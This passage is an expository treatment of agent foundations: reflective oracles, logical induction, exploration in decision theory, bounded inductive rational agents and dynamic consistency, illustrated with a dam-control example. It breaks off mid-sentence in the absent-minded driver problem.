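
1. Construct a hypothesis that follows the rule for even bits and copies the predictor's own probabilities for odd bits.
2. The oracle makes those probabilities available to other programs, so this hypothesis belongs to the class over which the predictor averages.
3. The predictor always gives the observed sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any hypothesis in the class gives it. So the hypothesis can outperform it by only a limited total amount.
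4. The two agree on odd bits, so any difference comes from even bits. The predictor must therefore become almost certain of the right answer on even bits.

Kusum proves this for any computable rule that gives lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit. Let d be the distance by which the predictor's probability falls outside these limits. If the true probabilities always stay within the limits, the expected sum of d² over all time is at most (K + C) · ln 2 / 2, where K is the length in bits of the rule's shortest description and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, the sum would be at most about 35, and the expected number of misses larger than 0.1 would be at most about 3,500 in an infinite sequence. An agent with an oracle can therefore learn regularities in a world that it cannot model completely.

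### Prediction in place of trust

In the earlier dam example, the program in control may hand over to a faster one. If both can consult the same reflective oracle, the old program can write a simulation of the next year under its successor that outputs 1 if the reservoir overflows. By asking the oracle about different values of p, it can find the probability of an overflow as accurately as it likes. It can do the same for each gate the successor might open.

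The old program doesn't need a general reason to trust its successor, because it can look up what the successor will do. The Vingean principle requires trust without such prediction, so reflective oracles do not explain how that trust is possible. They show that agents can have consistent and exact beliefs about themselves and one another if computing those beliefs takes no resources. Limit-computability does not remove this idealisation, since a program that must open or close a gate within the hour cannot tell whether its approximation is good enough. It needs probabilities it can compute in that time.

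## Probabilities for unfinished computations

An agent that has to act before it can finish a calculation needs an estimate of the result. Searching for proofs doesn't give it one, because the agent either finds a proof in time or learns nothing. Suppose the program at the dam has an hour to decide whether to open a gate, and the simulation that would show whether the reservoir will overflow takes a week. The text of the simulation already determines the result, so the program's uncertainty is logical. The program needs a probability of overflow that it can compute within the hour and improve if it gets more time.

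### Why every theorem gets probability 1

Standard probability theory was no help with the bet on a digit of pi because it assigns probability 1 to every theorem. This follows from the rule that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A theorem follows from the axioms alone, so every sentence implies it, and an agent must be at least as confident of the theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

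The usual defence of the probability axioms is that if an agent bets according to probabilities that break them, a bookmaker can sell it a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this standard is too demanding for logical facts, because the bookmaker only has to know a fact that the agent doesn't. Someone who has calculated a remote digit of pi can take money from anyone who hasn't, but this doesn't make the loser irrational.

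Hacking responded in 1967 by requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the agent has established that A implies B. The agent can then be unsure about the digit before computing it, but the relaxed rule doesn't determine what probability it should assign.

In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed assigning probabilities to logical claims to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, yet the anomaly still counted strongly in the theory's favour. This is puzzling because an agent already certain of the anomaly learns nothing by conditioning on it again. Garber suggested that the physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the anomaly. His proposal does not settle how probable such a claim should be before anyone has derived it.

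In 1964, Haim Gaifman described what probabilities should look like after all reasoning is finished. They are coherent if theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are incompatible. An agent with limited time can try to approach a coherent assignment, but the hard part is giving sentences sensible probabilities before it finds a proof. Getting the theorems right in the limit is easy and not very useful, since an agent could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 when it finds a proof.

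Gaifman also wanted an agent's confidence in a claim about all numbers to approach 1 as it checks every case. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable procedure can approach probabilities that meet this requirement, satisfy a weak form of coherence and avoid certainty about sentences that have no proof or disproof.

### A sentence about its own probability

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities faces another problem, which extra computing time doesn't solve. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences yields a sentence L that is true exactly when P(L) < 1/2, where P(L) is the probability the agent assigns to L. Suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly.

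- If P(L) < 1/2, the agent is certain of this. It is therefore certain that L is true, so P(L) = 1.
- If P(L) ≥ 1/2, the agent is certain that L is false, so P(L) = 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no coherent agent has perfect knowledge of its own probabilities. L is similar to the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which underlies Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

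Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász nearly solved the problem in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They required slightly less self-knowledge. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent then knows each of its probabilities to within any margin, but doesn't have to know the exact value. If P(L) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that P(L) is between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore certain of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were 0.7, the agent would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 1/2. At 1/2 there is no contradiction, because the agent is certain that P(L) is within a millionth of 1/2 but gives even odds to P(L) being just below 1/2.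 A fixed-point argument, like the one for reflective oracles, shows that some coherent assignment meets this requirement for all sentences at once.

This agent still has imperfect knowledge of its own probabilities. P(L) is exactly 1/2, yet the agent gives probability 1/2 to the false claim that P(L) is lower. A more serious limitation is that the argument proves a suitable assignment exists without showing how to compute it. The assignment is also coherent, so it gives every theorem probability 1 and describes an agent with no calculations left to do.

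### Betting against an agent with limited time

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) keeps the betting argument but limits what the bookmaker can compute. On each day n, the agent gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is its probability for φ. A share of φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through proofs. By day n, it might have found every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent's task is to set good prices for sentences that the prover has not yet proved or disproved.

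A trader is a program that produces a trading rule each day. The rule determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

The number of shares a trader buys or sells must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could make money at every price from a sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below 0.5, by buying it below 0.5 and selling it at 0.5 or above. If a trader's rule is continuous and changes from buying to selling as the price rises, it must do neither at some price in between.

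Suppose a share of a sentence A and a share of its negation, not-A, each cost 0.4. A trader buys one of each for 0.8. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth 1 and the trader gains 0.2 without knowing which one is true. The trader can repeat this every day if the prices don't change. If each share cost 0.6, the trader could instead sell one of each for 1.2 and owe only 1.

A continuous rule can cover both cases. Let δ be 1 minus the sum of the two prices. The trader buys δ shares of each sentence, or sells |δ| shares of each if δ is negative. The shares cost δ(1 − δ) and are worth δ, so the trader gains δ². At prices of 0.4 and 0.4, this is 0.04 a day. The trader never loses, and its total profit is unlimited unless δ shrinks towards 0, so the agent has to move the sum of the two prices towards 1.

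Many sentences stay undecided for a long time or forever, so Garrabrant and colleagues needed a way to value shares that have not paid out. A plausible world on day n labels every sentence true or false, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence proved by then true. A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value its shares would have there. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

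For example, suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and the prover doesn't prove it until day 100. A trader buys one share a day. On day 99 the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, where the trader has lost 49.5. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth on day n is 0.5n. Its losses never exceed 49.5 and its gains are unlimited, so it exploits the prices.

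The logical induction criterion is then:

No efficiently computable trader exploits the prices.

A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion. Someone who happens to know a remote digit of pi can still win a bet against it, but no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) treats this as a precise version of the efficient-market hypothesis, which roughly holds that traders cannot systematically beat market prices.

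### How to find prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices for any theorem prover. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one and then sets prices that this combined trader cannot beat.

1. List the traders. No general test can determine whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid trading rule by then, it makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in the list. Trader number k starts trading on day k.
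2. Limit their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that can never lose more than b in any plausible world. It scales down trades that could exceed this limit and stops the copy if its budget runs out. A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.
3. Combine the copies. The algorithm multiplies the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds everything up. The combined trader can lose at most 2 in total. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, so could the combined trader, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's bets.
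4. Set the day's prices. Take any list of prices for the sentences that the combined trader might trade. Add to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell, and replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0. It can't make a profit on either.
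5. Approximate those prices. The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world. Its gains over all days then add up to at most 1.

The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the prices, and by step 3 neither does any efficient trader.

As an example of step 4, suppose there is only one sentence, and the combined trader buys 0.7 − p shares at price p. Adding this to p gives 0.7, whatever p was, and at that price the trader buys nothing.

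### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other properties from the criterion, usually by describing an efficient trader that would get rich if the property failed. These results assume that the theory behind the prover is consistent.

The price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could gain at least 0.2 per cycle by buying a share when the price was low and selling it when the price was high. The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense, and every sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. Sawin and Demski's result shows that these prices cannot meet Gaifman's requirement about general claims.

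A logical inductor also learns patterns among theorems before the prover reaches them. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems such that a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, however hard φₙ is to prove. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n increases. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. The prover can verify the claim for any particular input n by running the program, which might take a billion days. Once n is large enough, the inductor is still almost certain by day n that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. If the inductor kept underpricing these theorems, a trader could repeatedly buy one, wait for the proof and collect 1.

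The agent may still be unable to predict which of the three outputs the program will give, but its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 eventually add up to about 1, for the same reason that the prices of A and not-A do.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without rigorous proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones he couldn't yet prove.

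The market's prices approach the right frequency when claims have no usable pattern. An example is the set of claims that particular, very remote decimal digits of pi are 7. Their prices approach 0.1 if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a group of them that is true more or less often than one time in ten. No one has proved that pi's digits meet this condition, so the example assumes it.

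Calibration is harder to guarantee. An agent is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the sentences to which it gives probability 0.8 are true. Suppose a series of sentences comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain remote digit, different for each block, is even, and all false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict the digits should give each sentence probability 0.5, and calibration then requires about half the sentences to be true. But each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier blocks together, so at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true after a true block, and at most about 10 per cent after a false one.

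The calibration theorem allows for such swings. It applies to any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, provided the theory can prove or refute each one. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n lies between a and b for infinitely many n. Among those sentences, the proportion that are true either converges to a value between a and b or, if it never converges, keeps returning arbitrarily close to some value in that range.

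### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Because the prices come from a program, arithmetic can express sentences about them, and the agent has to price those sentences too. Suppose the sentence for day n is "today's price of φₙ is between 0.6 and 0.7". The agent's probability for this sentence approaches 1 if the price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and approaches 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin shrinks to 0 over time. The agent's knowledge of its own beliefs is therefore accurate but never perfectly precise, as in the 2013 result, but here a program can compute those beliefs.

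This lack of precision lets the agent handle sentences like L. Let Lₙ be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. If the agent regularly priced these sentences noticeably below 0.8, they would be true, and traders would profit by buying them. If it regularly priced them noticeably above 0.8, they would be false, and traders would profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 0.8 so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, though it appears to be below 0.8 about 80 per cent of the time.

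The agent also comes to trust the theory it reasons in. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the agent assigns on day n to the theory having no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that the theory has no proof of a contradiction of any length stays below 1 even in the long run, because by Gödel's theorem the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

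### Trusting one's later beliefs

An agent that expects to think for longer should expect its later beliefs to be better. On day n, the agent gives a sentence φₙ the probability Pₙ(φₙ). Let Q be the probability it will give φₙ on a later day f(n), where f can be any schedule for which computing f(n) takes time at most polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues show that the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(Q), the agent's expectation of Q on day n, approaches 0 as n grows. So a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already be convinced today.

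An agent may not trust its later beliefs even if its present probability for a statement equals the probability it expects, on average, to give that statement later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that gives φ probability 0.5. The agent expects to find out later whether φ is true, and then to give φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its later probability is therefore 0.5 on average, the same as its present one, but it expects its later belief about φ to be wrong.

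The self-trust theorem excludes this agent. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose an agent now thinks Goldbach's conjecture is unlikely. If the agent learned that it would later give the conjecture a probability above 0.95, it would raise its current probability to at least about 0.95.

The exact theorem replaces the condition "Q > pₙ" with a number, Ind, that changes smoothly. Ind is 0 if Q is at most pₙ and 1 if Q is above pₙ by more than a small margin, and it rises in a straight line in between. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

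Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks to 0 as n increases.

The smooth cutoff is necessary because of self-referential sentences. Let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the agent learns exactly that its later probability will be at least 0.5, it can infer that φ is false, so it should give φ probability 0 instead of deferring to its later self. With a smooth cutoff, it learns only approximately what its later probability will be, and it can defer to that probability without contradiction.

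Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proofs from trusting its later conclusions in this general way. A logical inductor avoids the obstacle by using high probability instead of proof and by tolerating small errors.

This trust is limited. If the agent becomes almost certain that Q will not exceed pₙ, both sides of the inequality approach 0, and the theorem no longer constrains what the agent would believe if Q did exceed pₙ. The theorem also applies only to later prices from the same process, so it doesn't show that a successor with a different design would have good beliefs, or that a successor with good beliefs would act well on them.

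### Guarantees without deadlines

The theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit, but they give no bound on how long an agent has to wait. No computable function can give one in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every ε > 0, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by running the prover and watching the sentence's price at the same time. If the sentence were a theorem, the prover would eventually find a proof. If it weren't, its limiting price would be below 1, so for some ε its price would fall below 1 − ε after the calculated day. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

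The criterion also places no restriction on early beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the criterion would still hold, because traders can make only a limited profit from a limited number of mistakes. An agent that has to act by day 1,000 could therefore have any beliefs up to that day and still meet the criterion. The 2016 algorithm does produce definite prices for day 1,000, but they depend on arbitrary choices such as the order in which it lists the traders.

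The algorithm is also extremely slow. Each day it tries one list of prices after another and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences the combined trader might trade. With 100 sentences, there could be about 10³⁰ combinations. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. The dam's program could not use it to get a reliable estimate within an hour, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents logical induction in its 2016 form, as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

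Logical counterfactuals remain a problem too. An agent can calculate the probability of A given B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. If B is consistent with the theory, these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for the theory with B added. But if B is "the agent takes the ten dollars" and the theory can prove that the agent takes the five, adding B makes the theory inconsistent, and the theorems about good beliefs no longer apply.

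The price of B then approaches 0, as does the price of "B, and the agent gets nothing". Two numbers that both approach 0 can have any ratio. With prices of 0.001 and 0.0009 on some day, the agent gives probability 0.9 to getting nothing if it takes the ten. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such impossible cases.

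## Learning to decide with limited computation

An agent that has good probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't finished needs a rule for turning them into choices. The obvious rule is the evidential one, which picks the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. A logical inductor can supply these conditional expectations, but they are unreliable for actions the agent never takes.

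### A pessimistic estimate that nothing corrects

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that follows this rule, faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and always takes the five dollars. Traders in the inductor's market can make conditional bets, which return the stake if the condition is false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. Each day it bets that the payoff will be 5 if the agent takes the five, and separately that the payoff will be 0 if the agent takes the ten. The other traders are too poor to move these prices much, so the agent takes the five. The first bet is correct and the market cancels the second, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

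These prices meet the logical induction criterion, because nobody can profit by correcting the price of a bet that the market always cancels.

Comments on Garrabrant's post suggest that ideas from provability can fix this case. The agent can easily prove that if it takes the ten, the payoff is 10. If the inductor gave probability 1 to whatever the agent had already proved, and its probabilities followed the rules for "and", "or" and "not", it would rule out the agent taking the ten and getting 0. But an agent needs an inductor mainly for problems in which it cannot find such proofs in time and has to generalise from experience.

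### Exploration

Exploration supplies that experience. In a short talk, *What would I do? Self-prediction in simple algorithms*, Garrabrant considers a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. An agent that only compares conditional chances of winning may go right for ever, because it wrongly believes that left would lose. He adds two rules, where ε is a small number such as 0.01:

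1. If the probability of going left is below ε, go left.
2. If the probability of going right is below ε, go right.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional chance of winning.

The first two rules are a probabilistic form of the chicken rule. If the inductor kept pricing "the agent goes left" below 0.01, the agent would go left and traders would profit by buying the sentence. So even an agent that prefers right goes left about one time in a hundred, at moments the inductor can't predict. Bets on the results of going left are then settled, and the agent learns that going left always wins. In the long run, it goes left about 99 per cent of the time.

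Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew when it was not about to explore, it could treat those times as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from exploring.

Letting ε shrink to 0 as the agent learns fails if ε shrinks at a rate that is quick to compute. Suppose ε is 1/n on day n, and consider only days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A trader can keep the probability of going left just above ε on those days by buying shares in it. If the agent never goes left on them, the shares are worthless, but buying one on each day costs only about 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … ≈ 0.11. The trader can afford this forever, so the agent never explores on those days and can keep false beliefs about them. Under more elaborate schemes that do work, the agent explores infinitely often on every set of days that is quick to compute, while the overall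 fraction of exploratory days falls to 0.

### When exploring is fatal

Exploration is safe only if the agent can recover from a bad choice. The program at the dam, for example, should not open every gate at once to see what happens. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that agents that aim to learn to act optimally in any computable environment face this danger in general.

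An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class considered, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap therefore still counts as optimal if it does as well as anything could in that trap. If the true environment does not offer close to the maximum reward for ever, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or such an agent eventually loses all recognisable opportunities to bring it about.

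One such event is the agent's own destruction. The agent cannot rule out in advance that some untried course of action leads to great rewards, so it has to keep trying everything. If it repeatedly tries something that has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, the chance that it survives 500 attempts is less than 1 per cent. It escapes destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean losing many other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues note that the result applies to all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including those that use Thompson sampling. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it, but someone still has to find a mentor who knows what is safe.

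*Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove a forced exploration step for this reason. An agent has a better reason to explore when it expects the information to be worth more than the risk. Garrabrant's agents can't weigh information this way because they try to maximise each day's payoff separately.

### When exploring gives the wrong answer

An exploratory action can also have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. Stealing once as a random experiment might benefit the agent, because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the interviewer would not hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

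Garrabrant's post describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent takes either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and also receives 100p dollars, where p is the inductor's probability that it will take the five. An agent that takes the five on 99 days out of 100 receives about 104 dollars on each of those days. On the remaining days it explores by taking the ten and receives about 109, because p is still about 0.99. It concludes that the ten is better by 5 dollars and switches. Then p falls to about 0.01, and the agent receives about 11 dollars a day. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied end up taking both boxes for the same reason.

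A predictor much more powerful than the agent would remove this difficulty, since it could foresee the exploratory steps and respond to them. *Predictable Exploration* considers making those steps easy for everyone to foresee. The environment then responds to them as it would to deliberate choices. But the agent can foresee them too, so they no longer give it good expectations about the actions it knows it won't take.

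### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a theory of bounded inductive rationality that does not start from probabilities. In this theory, an agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. In round t, the agent chooses one option, states an estimate of its payoff, and then receives a payoff rₜ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no payoff to the options the agent does not choose. The agent aims only for a high payoff in the current round.

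The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a payoff. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. A hypothesis's record is the sum of (payoff − promise) over the rounds in which the agent tests it.

A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two requirements:

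- **No overestimation.** The average of (estimate − payoff) over the first T rounds has no positive limit. For any margin, it eventually stays below that margin.
- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, one of two things holds. Either it promises more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds, or its record, as it stands in the rounds where it promises more, falls without limit.

The first requirement alone is very weak, because an agent that always estimated 0 would meet it whatever it chose. Suppose that one option always gives a reward of 0.6, and that the agent's hypotheses include one that recommends this option and promises 0.6. This hypothesis's record is always 0, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it, and coverage requires the agent to estimate at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds. By the first requirement, the agent must then receive at least 0.6 on average.

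### An auction over eight rounds

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at 0.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or the balance of its account, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the payoff.
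4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. After round t, hypothesis number i receives 1/(t · i²).

Consider the earlier offer in which a₀ pays 0.5 and a₁ pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses a₀. Taking a₁ therefore always pays 0. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Number 1 recommends a₁ and promises 1, and number 2 recommends a₀ and promises 0.5. If number 1 wins the tie in round 1, the auction runs as follows, with figures rounded:

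| Round | Bid for a₁ | Bid for a₀ | Option taken | Estimate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | a₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | a₀ | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.5 | a₁ | 0.58 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.5 | a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.5 | a₁ | 0.51 | 0 |

In round 2, hypothesis 1 pays its whole balance of 1 and earns nothing, so it has only its new allowance of 0.5 to bid in round 3. From round 5 on, it has to save more than 0.5 from its allowances to win again, which takes longer each time because the allowances shrink. The next tests come in rounds 13 and 22, and the agent takes a₁ fewer than 30 times in the first million rounds. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1, so the record falls without limit, as coverage requires.

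The same accounting works for any hypotheses. No balance falls below 0, so the winning bids, which are the agent's estimates, add up to at most the payoffs plus the allowances. The agent's total overestimation is therefore at most the total allowance, which is less than 24 over a million rounds even with infinitely many hypotheses. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, its balance must be too small to cover its promise. But its total allowance grows without limit, so its losses in tests must also grow without limit.

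### What these agents learn

The construction gives a computable agent whenever a program can list the hypotheses and each hypothesis is computable. Suppose each hypothesis needs time at most proportional to g(t) in round t, where g grows at least as fast as the logarithm of t. The agent then needs time g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. This extra factor is unavoidable if the hypotheses include everything computable within the time limit. If the agent itself ran within the limit, so would a hypothesis that promised 1 and always recommended an option the agent did not take, and the agent would never test that hypothesis. This argument assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 infinitely often.

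Suppose each round t has an option that pays at least Lₜ if the agent takes it, and the hypotheses can identify this option and calculate Lₜ in time. Then the agent's long-run average payoff is at least the average of Lₜ. A BRIA therefore learns to take the ten dollars, and no scheme can keep extracting money from it if it can decline at no cost. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box always pays a million, so the agent learns to take one box.

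The same theorem leads to a worse result in Garrabrant's version if the hypotheses can calculate p before the agent chooses. Taking the ten then always pays 10 + 100p, so a BRIA learns to earn at least that much on average. It can do this only by almost always taking the ten, whereas an agent that reliably took the five would earn about 105. Judging options by their actual payoffs therefore does not remove the second flaw of exploration.

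Another theorem covers payoffs that are fixed but look random to the agent. Suppose no selection rule that runs within the agent's time limit can pick out rounds in which an option's average payoff differs from its calculated mean. The agent then earns at least that mean on average. If distant binary digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, an agent that repeatedly chooses between a new digit and a fixed sum learns to take the digit when the sum is below 0.5 and the sum when it is higher.

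### Games between such agents

If two BRIAs play the same game in every round, each one's average payoff is eventually at least its maximin, the most it can guarantee with a fixed action whatever the other does. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin, some pair of BRIAs plays with long-run frequencies arbitrarily close to that pattern.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, each player's maximin is 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost always. Each considers only the current payoff, so they don't cooperate for the sake of later rounds. In the proof, both players estimate a payoff between 1 and 2 and usually cooperate. Occasionally, one player tests hypotheses that promise more, and in those rounds the other chooses the action worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting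 and promises 3 therefore yields only 1 whenever it is tested, and its record falls without limit.

This shows that cooperation is compatible with the theory, but not that it is likely. The two agents coordinate their tests so that defection always fails, and other BRIAs come arbitrarily close to always defecting against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a BRIA's frequencies of play converge to a Nash equilibrium.

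### Judging only the options taken

A BRIA compares each promised reward with the reward it then receives. It never has to estimate what an option it didn't take would have yielded, so it needs no account of logical counterfactuals. Theories of learning more often require an agent to minimise regret, the amount by which another option would have done better. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can require an agent to accept a lower reward.

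In their example, an agent takes a₁ with probability p. The reward for a₁ is 1/4 + p/2, and the reward for a₂ is p/4 higher. An agent that always takes a₁ (p = 1) receives 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because a₂ would have given it 1. An agent that always takes a₂ (p = 0) receives 0.25 and has no regret.

Promises also protect the agent from misleading tests. Suppose the agent chooses among several numbers and receives the one it picks. One policy always picks the largest number, and another sometimes picks a smaller one. If the agent happens to test the first policy mostly when all the numbers are small, that policy's average reward may look worse. But if a hypothesis recommends the largest number and promises that amount, the agent receives what was promised whichever rounds it uses for testing.

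The theory cannot guide a single novel choice. Its guarantees concern long-run averages, so a BRIA may make absurd bets on digits of pi for any finite number of rounds. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. *Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), which uses BRIAs in an argument about trusting successors, likewise guarantees only that certain errors vanish on average over many rounds.

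The theory also assumes that there is always another round. Suppose a hypothesis recommends opening every gate of the dam and promises a payoff of 1. Unless the agent's own estimate is 1 in all but finitely many rounds, coverage requires the agent to test this hypothesis infinitely often, and the first test might destroy the dam.

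## Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

A BRIA makes a new choice in each round. An agent could instead choose a whole policy in advance. The arguments for and against doing so arise even in simple problems involving a coin toss, so we can assume for now that the agent can do any calculation it needs.

### Plans that stop looking good

Suppose a woman can have either $100 in a year or $150 a week after that. She values money at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in weeks). Today the $100 is worth 100/53 ≈ 1.9 to her and the $150 is worth 150/54 ≈ 2.8, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up, the $100 is worth 100 and the $150, still a week away, is worth only 75, so she now wants to drop her plan and take the $100. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when she has to carry it out.

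The economist Robert Strotz analysed such conflicts in the 1950s. People can deal with them in several ways:

- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes she will follow it. She plans to wait, then takes the 100.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and rules out plans she won't carry out. She knows she will take the 100 unless she finds a way to tie her hands, such as paying someone to withhold it.
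- A resolute chooser carries out the best plan because she adopted it, so she waits for the 150. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this as rational.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan choosable if an agent that was sure to follow it could rationally settle on it in advance. He calls it implementable if, at each step, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Dynamic consistency, as he defines it, holds if the choosable plans are exactly the implementable ones. Schwarz doesn't expect it to hold for someone whose preferences change, like the woman with the 150 dollars, or whose beliefs change in odd ways.

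### The absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver in Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's 1997 problem has odd beliefs of this kind. There are two exits on her route. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second takes her home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. She can, however, randomise her choice.

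If she continues with probability p at any exit she meets, her expected payoff is

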